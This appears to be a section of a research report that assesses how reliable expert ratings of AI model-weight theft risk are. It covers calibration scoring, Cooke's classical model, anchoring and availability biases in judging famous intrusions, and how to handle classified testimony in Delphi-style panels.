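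Smaller American studies have had mixed results. Friedman cites an analysis of 199 official judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons. The judgments were overconfident at first but later improved. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) compared intelligence reports with a prediction market, where people bet on events. In Friedman's summary, the 99 forecasts by intelligence analysts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

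Working conditions probably explain much of the contrast. The surveyed officials answered quickly and alone, with little at stake. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager. RAND's experts were somewhere in between. They could discuss scores at the workshops, but many may have been rating attacks outside their field, and they were unlikely to learn whether they were right.

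### What training can and can't correct

In standard calibration training, people estimate probabilities, learn how accurate they were and try again. Friedman had only one session with each official, so he instead gave a random group about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier participants had been. That group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The reading improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time.

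*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* likewise lists training in probabilistic reasoning among the main predictors of accuracy in the tournament, along with working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

Consultants also promote calibration training for cybersecurity. Advisense's *The three steps of cyber risk management improvement* (2019) recommends it and notes that Douglas Hubbard, co-author with Richard Seiersen of a book on measuring cyber risk, does too. Its evidence is the author's experience that the training works well. Friedman's experiment makes this plausible, but the author's experience doesn't show that trained experts estimate the probability of attacks more accurately, let alone attacks by states.

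Training can also make judgments less accurate. The Canadian analysts' estimates were too close to 50 percent, so advice to be less certain would have made them worse. Mandel and Barnes tried making the estimates more extreme, for example by replacing 75 percent with 90 and 25 percent with 10. This reduced the typical gap between estimates and outcomes from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they had chosen the correction using the same forecasts on which they tested it, and they advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before doing anything similar.

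### Cooke's classical model

Researchers who know which experts are well calibrated can give them more influence on the result. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, describes a method that bases each expert's weight on seed questions, whose answers the researchers know or will soon know. It works as follows:

1. For every question, the expert gives a median and two limits, with a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the lower one and a 5 percent chance that it is above the upper one.
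2. These three numbers create four intervals. For a calibrated expert, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers to the seed questions should fall into them. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck.
3. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
4. The expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score. If the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off, the weight is zero.

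Let pᵢ be the four expected proportions and sᵢ the observed proportions for N seed questions. The distance between them is D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ). The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2ND. The information score for a question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that interval i covers.

Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions about the success rates of attacks, and the plausible range is 0 to 100 percent.

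| | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals (ideally 1, 9, 9, 1) | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Typical limits and median | 10%, 40%, 80% | 35%, 40%, 45% |
| Information score | 0.131 | 1.76 |
| Weight | 0.109 | 0.011 |
| Share of the total weight | 91% | 9% |

Expert D's ranges are much narrower, but eight of the 20 true values fall outside them, when only about two should. This lowers D's calibration score so much that the narrow ranges can't make up for it. With a cut-off of 0.05, D would have no influence.

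*Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* used the model to combine experts' estimates for 24 cyberattack scenarios, 16 against servers and eight against the programs people use to connect to them. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt used it to estimate how long a professional tester needs to find a previously unknown software flaw. For each of 16 types of project, the combined estimate gave the tester at least a 50 percent chance of finding a serious flaw within two weeks. These figures are weighted opinions rather than observed success rates, but the weights depend on how well the experts did on other questions.

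### Do the weights work on new questions?

Researchers can easily overestimate how well the model works. If they use 20 seed questions to set the experts' weights and then test the weighted average on the same 20, the average will tend to look good partly because some experts were lucky on those questions. A fair test uses some questions to set the weights and others to check the result.

Enough data exist to run such split tests. Cooke and Goossens explain in *Experience with Expert Judgment* that the European Union commissioned Delft University of Technology to review studies that had included seed questions, and that the university built a database from them. Several researchers have run split tests since the database was published in 2008.

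Researchers still dispute how much the weights help on new questions. Splitting the questions to test this leaves fewer for setting the weights, so a poor result may reflect the small sample rather than the method. But small samples are also a problem in normal use. Suppose an expert's 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. On ten seed questions, this expert still has a one in six chance of looking well calibrated, with ranges that contain the true answer to eight or more.

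### Seed questions for weight theft

The best seed questions would be about past thefts of model weights, but there are too few. Researchers can obtain answers to the following substitute questions.

| Subject | Example of a question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit prices | How much will a broker offer next month for a flaw that gives control of a particular phone? | Tools that states develop themselves and reuse |
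| Patch delays | How many days will a company take to fix a newly announced flaw on 90 percent of its servers? | Flaws nobody has announced, and attacks through people |
| Authorised tests | How many of 100 planned attempts will give the testers control of a machine? | Threats, bribes and the fear of prison |

Results from authorised tests are the most comparable to the ratings, because they are success rates. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, report a result that could serve as a seed question. They chose attack tools based on automated scans and ran them 1,223 times following a fixed plan. Only eight attempts succeeded, about 0.7 percent, all with the same tool. They concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who can't adapt the tools.

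In the Baltic exercise, the success rate was about 50 times as high. The attackers there were mostly specialists, and every service in the part of the network that the researchers studied had a severe flaw. An expert who assumes the wrong conditions could therefore miss the answer to a seed question by a factor of 50 without misjudging attackers. Experts may also remember published results. A developer could avoid both problems by describing a planned test in detail, collecting the experts' estimates and only then running the test.

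Ordinary security records can also be used to check experts' judgments. *Experiences from Using Indicators to Validate Expert Judgments in Security Risk Analysis* (2012) describes an analysis that compared experts' likelihood estimates with measured indicators. *Experts as a service*, a 2026 Australian Cyber Conference presentation, proposes a platform where practitioners forecast events such as the downtime after a ransomware attack, with more weight given to those with better track records. The proposal is a concept and not yet evidence that this works.

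### From patch delays to state espionage

Good answers about patch delays are some evidence of how an expert handles uncertainty in general. Friedman found similar biases whether officials judged current facts or future events, and whether they used numbers or words. An expert whose ranges are far too narrow on every seed question will probably also give ranges that are too narrow on questions about espionage.

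People usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, although the Canadian analysts became more cautious. An expert who is well calibrated on familiar software flaws may therefore be overconfident about a top-priority state operation.

Resolution is even less likely to carry over, because it depends on knowing the subject. Answering questions about exploit prices well doesn't show that an expert can tell which engineers a foreign service could recruit. The classical model could also make the ratings worse. If a former intelligence officer does badly on 20 questions about patches, the model may give them almost no weight, including on bribery, where they may be the only panelist with direct experience.

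Weighting experts separately for each category of attack would help. A developer could use authorised tests to set the weights for software attacks, and staged break-ins to set them for physical attacks. Secret state operations lack suitable seed questions, so there it would be better to use results from the other categories only to warn experts about overly narrow ranges, not to weight their judgments.

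### What miscalibration would do to RAND's ratings

Neither RAND study describes a test of its experts' calibration, such as scoring them on questions with known answers.

Such errors matter most at the bottom of the scale, because RAND's benchmarks include protection against an attack once the attack's score rises from 1 to 2, which happens at a 20 percent chance of success. The error in the Baltic exercise was large, but 80 and 33 percent are both above this threshold, so correcting it would not have moved any protection to another level.

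Smaller errors could have more effect. If RAND's experts were like Friedman's officials, attacks they gave a 10 percent chance would succeed 32 percent of the time. Those attacks would score 1 when they should score 2, and developers would protect against them too late. If the experts were like the Canadian analysts, an attack they gave a 25 percent chance would have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding. It would score 2 when it should score 1, and developers would protect against it too early.

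A useful test would therefore focus on events that experts consider unlikely. Suppose they give each of 20 staged attacks a 10 percent chance of success. If they are right, five or more would succeed only about 4 percent of the time. If the true chance is 30 percent, five or more would succeed about 76 percent of the time. Twenty well-chosen tests would thus have a good chance of revealing an error large enough to change the benchmarks, at least for attacks that a developer can stage.

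## Do famous intrusions and past experience distort the ratings?

Famous intrusions and past experience probably distort the ratings in both directions. A spectacular case can make a rare method look common, while undetected attacks, or attacks an expert has never heard of, leave ratings too low. Neither RAND study measured these effects. RAND may have added another distortion by showing experts tentative scores before they commented. Much of what experts know about attackers also dates from before AI agents could carry out part of an attack.

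### A number already in mind

Anchoring occurs when a number or case already in mind pulls a later estimate toward it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

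Knowing the subject doesn't prevent anchoring either. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale had estate agents tour a house and value it. The agents all received the same information except for the asking price, which the researchers varied. The table below shows the average valuations for the lowest and highest asking prices, as given in EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*.

The last column shows what psychologists call the anchoring index, which is the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between their anchors. At 0 percent the anchor has no effect, and at 100 percent the estimates are as far apart as the anchors.

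| Question | Low anchor | High anchor | Estimate after low anchor | Estimate after high anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African share of UN members | 10% | 65% | 25% | 45% | 36% |
| Value of a house (estate agents) | $119,900 | $149,900 | $114,204 | $128,754 | 49% |
| Height of Mount Everest | 2,000 feet | 45,500 feet | 11,800 feet | 34,500 feet | 52% |

The Everest figures come from *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), which repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Ten of the effects held up consistently, including anchoring, which was stronger than in the original study. The anchoring test used questions from a 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman, not the wheel of fortune, according to FORRT's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, an online record of replications.

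Later studies of property had similar results. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that negotiators who knew the property market often gave little weight to pricing information that was hard to process and relied on the seller's asking price. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67 percent for estate agents.

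The effect can be much smaller when other people check the number. In more than 14,000 home sales, overpricing the average house by 10 to 20 percent raised the sale price by only $117 to $163. Buyers can compare a house with others nearby and lose money if they overpay, but nobody corrects a feasibility rating in this way.

### When the first estimate becomes the anchor

An expert's own first answer can also act as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which people chose between two bets. One paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time. Most chose the second bet, although its chance of winning was 48 percent and the first bet's was 50 percent. They apparently started from 90 percent and did not lower it enough.

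An expert who has just given each of four steps in a theft a 70 percent chance of success may overestimate the chance of the whole theft, putting it at 50 percent when multiplying the four chances gives 24 percent.

People make the opposite error when any one of several events is enough to cause the outcome. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees with access to read the weights and is 98 percent sure that any given one won't leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is almost two-thirds. Someone who starts from the 2 percent risk for each employee will probably guess far too low.

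### Cases that come to mind easily

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which Tversky and Kahneman call the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to remember, but fame also makes things memorable. In one experiment, people heard a list of well-known men and women and judged whether it had more men or more women. The men were more famous on some lists, and the women were more famous on others. For every list, people wrongly thought the more famous sex was more numerous.

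Recent events have a similar effect. Seeing an overturned car by the road makes accidents seem more likely for a while. An expert interviewed the week after a big breach may therefore give higher ratings than they would have a month earlier.

The heuristic also applies to imagined events. An expedition seems very dangerous after someone vividly describes everything that could go wrong, but seems safer than it is if the real dangers are hard to imagine. Underestimating the danger is the more worrying error in ratings of state operations, which may use methods that outsiders have never considered.

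### What three famous intrusions can and can't show

RAND uses Stuxnet, SolarWinds and the Lapsus$ thefts as examples of real attacks. All three are single successes, so none gives a success rate.

Stuxnet was malicious software, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. RAND notes that it used at least four zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor. Stuxnet shows that a determined attacker could reach equipment that a state was trying hard to protect, and had several such flaws to use in one operation.

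Stuxnet's success doesn't show how many similar operations failed or how much this one cost. RAND cites market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, so Stuxnet's four could cost from $40,000 to $10 million. A criminal group could afford the first sum, while the second is the whole budget of an OC4 operation. Stuxnet also had to get a small program into a protected site and break machines there, whereas a thief has to get terabytes of weights out. An expert who remembers Stuxnet when rating access to isolated networks should ask whether the same attackers could have removed that much data unnoticed.

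The SolarWinds attack shows how many organisations an attacker can reach by compromising one supplier. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the intruders added a backdoor to the company's software updates, which 18,000 organisations downloaded. They then chose more than 200 of these as valuable enough to attack further, including Microsoft and several US government departments.

About 1 percent of the 18,000 organisations suffered the second stage, but the attackers chose which ones to pursue, so this figure is not their success rate. All 200 victims were exposed by one successful compromise of one supplier, so they should not be counted as 200 separate pieces of evidence about supply chain attacks. The case also can't show how many other suppliers resisted similar attempts. A developer that did not use the software was safe from this route but may still have been vulnerable to the same attackers.

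RAND also cites SolarWinds in its descriptions of other attack vectors. The intruders forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud services and got around multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. One memorable operation could therefore raise an expert's scores in several rows of the matrix.

Lapsus$ was a loosely organised group with at least some teenage members. RAND reports that it reached sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta, Samsung and other companies. Its methods included deceptive messages aimed at particular people and SIM swapping (taking over a victim's phone number). The thefts show that attackers don't need a state's resources to get into large technology companies.

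The ages of Lapsus$ members are weak evidence of which attacker class they belong to. RAND's OC1 is a single person, while Lapsus$ was a group that attacked one company after another. An expert who thinks of its members as teenage amateurs may raise the scores for OC1 because of an operation that fits a higher class better. The public list of victims also leaves out the companies that kept the group out, and obtaining internal documents or source code doesn't show that the group could have copied a guarded file of several terabytes.

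### What experts never hear about

Two gaps reported by RAND push ratings down. Public cases are only a subset of real attacks, and some senior security experts assume certain state tools are infeasible.

The history of code-breaking shows how long such a gap can last. In the late 1980s, academics publicly discovered differential cryptanalysis, a technique that could undermine most of the ciphers then in use. RAND recounts that IBM had found it by 1974, and that the US National Security Agency already knew about it then. An academic cryptographer asked in 1980 whether a state had such a method would have had no example to recall, and might honestly have given a low rating that was wrong.

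Software flaws stay secret for less time, but still for years. RAND cites its own earlier study, in which the median time between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding the same flaw was five years.

Experts sometimes haven't heard of an attack tool that they could buy themselves. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that security staff know not to plug in a stray USB stick, but that most of them probably don't know about the $180 cable with a remote-control device hidden inside. He was sure that somebody would use such a cable if an attacker left it on a technology company's shelf. He had seen no reports of a real attack with one, so an expert who relies on known cases would have no case to base a judgment on.

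Two experts can be led astray in opposite directions by the same attacks. Imagine that a class of attacker carries out 40 operations, of which 20 succeed and 20 fail. (These figures are invented.)

| Source of knowledge | Successes known | Failures known | Apparent success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 20 | 20 | 50% | 3 |
| A defender, who notices blocked attempts more often than quiet successes | 5 | 15 | 25% | 2 |
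| A newspaper reader, who hears mostly about spectacular successes | 4 | 1 | 80% | 4 |

Averaging the two experts' estimates would give about 53 percent, which is close to the truth only because the panel happens to include one expert of each kind. A panel of only defenders would agree on a number that is much too low.

RAND's experts may also disagree partly because they know different things. Their views varied much more for states than for weaker attackers. RAND singles out side-channel attacks and direct access to zero-days at scale (learning about many flaws before vendors fix them) as vectors that drew many differing opinions. An expert who knows that China requires researchers to report such flaws to the government has a reason for a high rating that doesn't depend on any famous case. Someone unaware of the law might think that even a state has to find each flaw itself.

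Both disputed vectors enter the benchmarks with a score of exactly 2, so the lower opinion could have moved protection against each to the next level up.

### How strong was the pull of the tentative scores?

RAND's later rounds resembled the wheel-of-fortune experiment in that experts saw a number, judged whether it was right and suggested changes. Unlike the wheel's number, a tentative score reflects what other experts think, so moving towards it can be sensible. But the final scores don't show whether an expert moved because of a good argument or because the number was already there.

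The anchoring index gives a rough idea of how much could be at stake. Suppose an expert would privately give an attack a 25 or 30 percent chance, which scores 2, but first sees a tentative score of 1. If the expert takes that to mean about 10 percent, and the pull is as strong as in the experiments, these are the results:

| Strength of the pull | A private estimate of 25% becomes | A private estimate of 30% becomes |
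|---|---|---|
| 36% (wheel of fortune) | 19.5% | 22.7% |
| 49% (estate agents, 1987) | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| 67% (estate agents, later experiment) | 15.0% | 16.6% |

An expert who starts at 25 percent ends up agreeing with the score of 1 in all three cases, but one who starts at 30 percent does so only under the strongest pull. Anchoring would therefore matter mainly for estimates near the boundary between 1 and 2, where it could change a requirement.

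The order in which experts answer can also matter. Suppose one expert privately thinks an attack has a 50 percent chance and four others think 10 percent. Their average is 18 percent, a score of 1. Now suppose they answer one after another and learn nothing new about the attack, but each expert after the first gives a number halfway between their own view and the average so far. If the expert at 50 percent goes first, the final average is 30 percent, a score of 2. If that expert goes last, the final average is 14 percent, a score of 1.

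RAND asked experts to comment on scores they thought were mistaken, but such a request mostly brings out large disagreements. A busy expert who would have said 25 percent may not object to a score that means up to 20 percent.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoided part of the problem by collecting worksheets before their workshop. They kept RAND's 2024 framework but decided against using other existing ones, partly to avoid anchoring on earlier terminology and assumptions. Participants who had read the RAND study may still have remembered its scores. If those scores influenced the new panel, they did not stop it from rating weak attackers much higher than RAND had for some attacks, although the two studies may have used different scales.

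### Estimates first, stories second

Asking experts for private first estimates, as the IDEA protocol does, keeps them from anchoring on tentative scores. To measure how strongly the scores influence experts, the researchers can show them to a random half of the group and compare the two halves' answers. With 16 experts in each half, they would detect only a strong effect in any single row, but they could combine the results from all 38 rows to look for a weaker one.

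Famous cases need a different remedy, and a common suggestion is to give experts the base rate, or how often something happens in general, before discussing particular cases. This order alone may not help. In another experiment described by Tversky and Kahneman, people were told that a group consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or the other way round. When they knew nothing else about a member, they correctly put the chance that he was an engineer at 70 or 30 percent. They then read a description of a man that said he was able, motivated and well liked but said nothing about his work. Whichever mix they had been told, they now put the chance at 50 percent, ignoring the base rate.

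It is therefore better to make experts use the base rate than just to tell them about it. For social engineering, researchers could start with a survey that RAND cites, in which one in five organisations had an account compromised through targeted deceptive messages in 2021. Each expert would write down an estimate based on this figure, then list the cases or reasons that justify changing it. The figure is imperfect because it covers every attacker over a whole year instead of one operation, and because it comes from Barracuda, which sells email security. But an expert who raised the estimate from 20 to 70 percent would have to give more justification than a mention of Lapsus$.

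There is no useful base rate for secret state operations, because any count would include only the detected ones. Researchers could instead ask experts to name failed attempts as well as successes, and to say which famous cases they had in mind, in case several ratings are based on the same one.

The way a question is asked also affects how extreme the answers are. Tversky and Kahneman describe a test with 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Beijing. One group set limits for each quantity so that, in its judgment, the truth had only a 10 percent chance of lying beyond each limit. The truth lay beyond them 24 percent of the time. A second group was given those limits and estimated the chance that the truth lay beyond each one. Its average estimate was 34 percent, for events that happened 26 percent of the time. The first form of the question made people overconfident, while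 the second made them too cautious. Researchers could give each form to half the panel and treat a large difference between the answers as a warning that the ratings are less certain than either half believes.

### Experience from before AI agents

Past cases also reflect limits that may no longer apply. In the SolarWinds operation, a person controlled each of the more than 200 later attacks by hand. An expert could reasonably conclude that even a major intelligence service can handle only a few hundred targets at a time. If AI agents take over some of this work, the same service can attack more companies or spend more effort on each.

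Evidence about weak attackers can also go out of date. Holm and Sommestad's trial of ready-made attack tools suggested that novices fail because they can't adapt the tools. The 2026 comparison by Sperisen and colleagues suggests that AI agents can now do that for them. Both RAND panels gave their judgments before that comparison, the first by 2024 and the second around May 2025.

The seven vectors that RAND marked as able to change very rapidly are a poor guide to which requirements might change. The benchmarks already cover three of them at SL1, the lowest level, so a higher score can't make protection start any earlier. Requirements could change for some unmarked vectors, including the search for unknown software flaws, which AI agents can help with.

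| Attack vector | Marked as fast-changing | Scores for OC1 to OC3 | Protection enters at | If the class just below rises from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | Yes | 3, 4, 5 | SL1 | Already at the lowest level |
| Password cracking | Yes | 2, 2, 3 | SL1 | Already at the lowest level |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | Yes | 1, 2, 4 | SL2 | SL1 |
| Finding individual zero-days | No | 1, 2, 4 | SL2 | SL1 |
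| Code flaws in the access control system | No | 1, 1, 2 | SL3 | SL2 |

Past experience is still a useful guide to some kinds of attack. An armed break-in still requires people with weapons, and a spy who applies for a job still has to earn colleagues' trust. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, so some ratings could fall. Raising every rating by a point to allow for AI would therefore be no better justified than leaving them all unchanged.

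### When to ask the experts again

A striking new intrusion is a weak reason for a new round, because experts would be answering while the case was fresh in their minds. Better reasons would be evidence that an attack has crossed the 20 percent boundary for a particular class, or that something the experts assumed has stopped being true:

- **A test result.** Novices with an AI agent and $1,000 attack a copy of a company's network that has the SL1 protections and active defenders. If they succeed in clearly more than a fifth of attempts with a vector that scores 1 for OC1, the old score is probably wrong.
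- **A fall in prices.** The cheapest zero-days in RAND's range cost $10,000, which is the entire budget of an OC2 operation and ten times that of an amateur. If useful flaws became available for a few hundred dollars, the score of 1 for amateurs would lose much of its support.
- **A lost constraint.** Experts may have given a low rating because an attack needs rare skills or months of manual work. If they recorded that reason, researchers can check whether it still holds.
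- **Age.** Ratings that depend on AI capabilities could have an expiry date, perhaps six months after the experts gave them, while those for armed break-ins could last for years.

The new panel should include both earlier participants and newcomers, and none of them should see the old scores before answering. If the earlier participants raise a rating and the newcomers independently arrive at a similar one, the attack has probably become easier. If only the newcomers give a higher rating, the researchers may have chosen a different kind of expert.

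## What can be done with judgments whose reasons are secret?

Researchers can use judgments whose reasons are secret if they record how each expert knows what they claim, have someone with access check whether several experts relied on the same source, and show readers which ratings depend on unpublished evidence. RAND accepted testimony about secret attacks when several experts gave it, but did not mark the ratings it affected. Developers therefore can't tell which security requirements depend on evidence that outsiders can't check.

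### What the experts can't say

An American official who describes a classified operation to justify a rating could be committing a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) summarises the criminal laws and agency rules on such disclosures.

The restrictions continue even after a secret has leaked. The National Academies advise the US government on science, and members of some of their committees hold security clearances. The Academies' *OSEC Frequently Asked Questions* tells these members not to cite classified information, even if it is widely available online, and to answer "No comment" if someone raises it. Some of RAND's examples of real attacks come from leaks, including Edward Snowden's disclosures and the CIA files known as Vault 7. The officials who know whether these public accounts are accurate can't discuss them.

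Contracts limit what company staff can say. RAND accepts that developers have security information they can't responsibly share with outsiders. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that companies often play down the effect of a theft. But company staff can speak if their employer permits it, unlike officials, who can't set aside secrecy law.

Company experts will probably be able to tell future panels less as security improves, because some security measures restrict what employees can disclose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include separate non-disclosure agreements for each compartment of know-how in their benchmark for the third security level, and reviews of what employees publish in their benchmark for the fourth.

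### Testimony in the RAND study

RAND included a small number of advanced attack vectors under its rule on testimony from multiple experts, but did not say which ones. Its matrix has a symbol for fast-changing attacks but none for attacks that depend on testimony.

Readers can only guess from the examples why an attack vector was listed. For the penetration of physical hardware security, RAND describes four techniques, such as freezing a computer's memory to extract encryption keys, and says that skilled states are capable of such attacks, but it names no victim. The vector may have been listed because of testimony, or because most of the experts who commented thought it likely.

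Testimony also supplied at least one number. Many classified networks with no internet connection run automated tests to check that no data can get out. One unnamed expert said that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on such networks. A capable attacker could use these lapses to remove data. But readers don't know whether the figure is for one network or all of them, or whether the expert had seen the records or heard the number from a colleague.

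### Reasons to believe the witnesses

People with access to secret cases know things that the rest of a panel can't. Many of RAND's national security interviewees know of state attacks, most of which never became public. Ignoring their testimony would make the ratings too low for the attackers that the top two security levels are supposed to stop.

Agreement between witnesses is also some evidence if they learned of the attacks separately. According to Nevo, the study consulted national security experts from several countries, and people who had worked in both offensive and defensive operations. Two officials from different countries are less likely to have read the same file than two from the same agency, although allies share intelligence.

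Some secret capabilities have later turned out to be real. The United States knew during the Second World War that electronic equipment gives off signals that can reveal its data, but RAND dates the first unclassified paper on this to 1985. The export version of TETRA, a radio encryption standard used by police forces, had been deliberately weakened since 1995, but this became public only in 2023.

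But such cases don't show how often a witness who hints at a secret capability is right, because false hints rarely become public in the same way. Some suspicions also stay unresolved, such as the hypothesis that a Russian cryptographic standard contains a backdoor.

### Reasons to doubt them

Outsiders cannot check whether the witness to a secret case misremembered it, or whether the target was much easier to attack than an AI developer. If the case were public, another expert could point out either problem.

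The witness's employer may also benefit from a particular answer. An intelligence agency can use a high estimate of a rival's abilities to justify its own budget. But an agency that uses an attack method itself may prefer everyone to think it is infeasible, so the bias could raise or lower the estimate.

Secrecy can also hide reasons for a low rating. Suppose an official knows that a foreign service tried ten times to place agents in technology companies and failed every time. The official can't reveal these failures, just as they couldn't reveal a success. If people hint at alarming cases more readily than at reassuring ones, the panel will hear mostly about the attempts that succeeded.

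Public evidence can rule out some extreme claims. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would. He thought known attacks clearly refuted the first view. He thought the second was somewhat overstated, because states are known to have wanted some information and failed to get it. Many ratings between these extremes remain possible, and secret knowledge could make the most difference there.

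### Three witnesses or one?

Three witnesses who rely on one source can be worth little more than a single witness. Suppose researchers think there is a 20 percent chance that states have successfully used a certain attack. If they have, each official asked has a 60 percent chance of testifying to it. If they haven't, each still has a 15 percent chance of doing so, because of a false rumour or a misunderstanding. (All these figures are invented.)

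Bayes' rule shows how much the testimony should change the estimate:

Odds after the testimony = odds before × (chance of the testimony if the attack is real ÷ chance of it if not)

The odds that the attack is real start at 1 to 4, or 20 percent. One official's testimony is four times as likely if the attack is real than if it isn't (60 ÷ 15), so it raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Testimony from three independent officials multiplies the starting odds by 4³, or 64, which gives 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if all three are repeating the same briefing, their testimony counts only once, and the probability stays at 50 percent.

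Researchers usually won't know whether the witnesses share a source. If *c* is the chance that they do, the odds are multiplied by:

[(1 − c) × 0.6³ + c × 0.6] ÷ [(1 − c) × 0.15³ + c × 0.15]

| Chance that all three share a source | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 94% |
| 10% | 14.1 | 78% |
| 50% | 5.3 | 57% |
| 100% | 4 | 50% |

Even a one in ten chance that officials relied on the same source removes much of the benefit of their agreement. One false report can easily mislead three officials who would be unlikely to make the same mistake separately.

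The number of people asked also matters, though RAND's rule mentions only the experts who testified. Suppose the researchers asked ten independent officials, and seven said they knew of no such attack. With the same figures, the probability falls to about 8 percent, because six of the ten would be expected to know about the attack if it were real. If those seven instead declined to answer because the rules forbid them to, their silence is not evidence, and the probability returns to 94 percent. Researchers therefore need to record "I know of none" and "I can't comment" as different answers.

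Even certainty that an attack has happened wouldn't by itself justify a score above 1.

### Why secrecy weakens a Delphi study

Delphi feedback works best when experts exchange reasons as well as numbers. Suppose four engineers each give an attack a 10 percent chance of success, and an official who knows of two real cases but can't disclose them gives it 60 percent. The engineers see one high answer with no explanation, so they have little reason to change theirs. The facilitator then asks the official to justify the number. Whether the official refuses or moves closer to the others, the median stays at 10 percent.

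At a workshop without anonymity, by contrast, everyone can see that the high number comes from a national security official, and they may assume there is secret evidence behind it. If the engineers all move to 50 percent, the result looks like agreement among five experts but depends on one person's unexplained judgment. The engineers also cannot object that the two victims had much weaker defences than an AI developer.

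A facilitator can recover some of the lost information by asking what the attack requires instead of where it happened. The official might be able to say that it takes a small team and a month of preparation, or that searching people as they leave would stop it. The engineers could then judge whether those conditions apply to a developer.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a disagreement that secret reasons might explain. Some participants with a background in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections, such as soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals, were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states. They may have known of real attacks, or they may have been used to working in buildings that had these protections. The study's coding labels can't be used to tell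 which, because none of them recorded how participants knew what they claimed.

### A code for how the expert knows

Researchers could ask each expert to attach a code to every rating:

| Code | Basis of the rating |
|---|---|
| A | The expert carried out, stopped or investigated a real case |
| B | The expert read an official account of a real case |
| C | Someone told the expert about a real case |
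| D | The expert knows of no case but infers the rating from the attacker's staff, tools or past behaviour |
| E | The rating depends only on public information |

Three ratings with code A are more likely to be independent than three with code C, which may all come from the same conversation. The codes would also show when an official is relying on the same newspaper reports as everyone else.

But nobody can verify a code without access to the evidence, so an expert who wants more influence could falsely claim direct knowledge. A code can also reveal a secret. If an official gives code A to armed break-ins at AI developers, readers learn that at least one has probably happened. Researchers may therefore have to publish only totals for a whole category of attacks, such as "four of nine ratings came from direct knowledge".

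### A cleared panel with a public summary

A panel whose members all have clearances can discuss some of the secret reasons in a secure room. The National Academies' *Additional Observations on Foundational Cybersecurity Research* (2017) comes from a study that tried this. A US government working group on cyber research requested the study, which dealt with future research goals, not the likelihood of attacks. It had three phases:

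1. The committee gathered preliminary information and published nothing.
2. It continued its work and published a report based only on public information.
3. It held a limited set of briefings in May 2017 and wrote a classified annex. The speakers came from the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the military research agency DARPA and two companies. Not every committee member was able to take part.

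The plan also called for a brief public report on the third phase. But the Office of the Director of National Intelligence decided that the entire annex was classified, so the public version contains only background, including the names of the organisations that gave briefings. Readers can't tell whether the secret material supported or contradicted the public report.

A panel on weight theft could usefully copy the order of the phases by publishing ratings based on open evidence, then letting cleared members rate the same attacks again with access to secret files. Before starting, the panel should get the agency to agree that a minimal result can be made public, such as whether each rating went up, went down or stayed the same. Otherwise developers may learn nothing from the second round, even if it helps officials.

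The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016) explains that a clearance only makes a person eligible for access, and that they must also show a "need to know" for specific material. About 4.2 million people had clearances in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), but presumably very few of them could see files on attacks against AI developers. The agency decides what to show the panel, so if it wants high ratings, it could show mostly successful attacks.

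Security rules also make classified work harder. By default, the National Academies don't let members take even unclassified notes in classified sessions, and a member's clearance ends when the contract or their part in the project ends. A panel that needed to update its ratings a year later might need a new contract first.

### Review before publication

Experts can also write down their reasons and ask the government to review the text before publication. This may allow them to publish a general explanation with the names, dates and methods removed.

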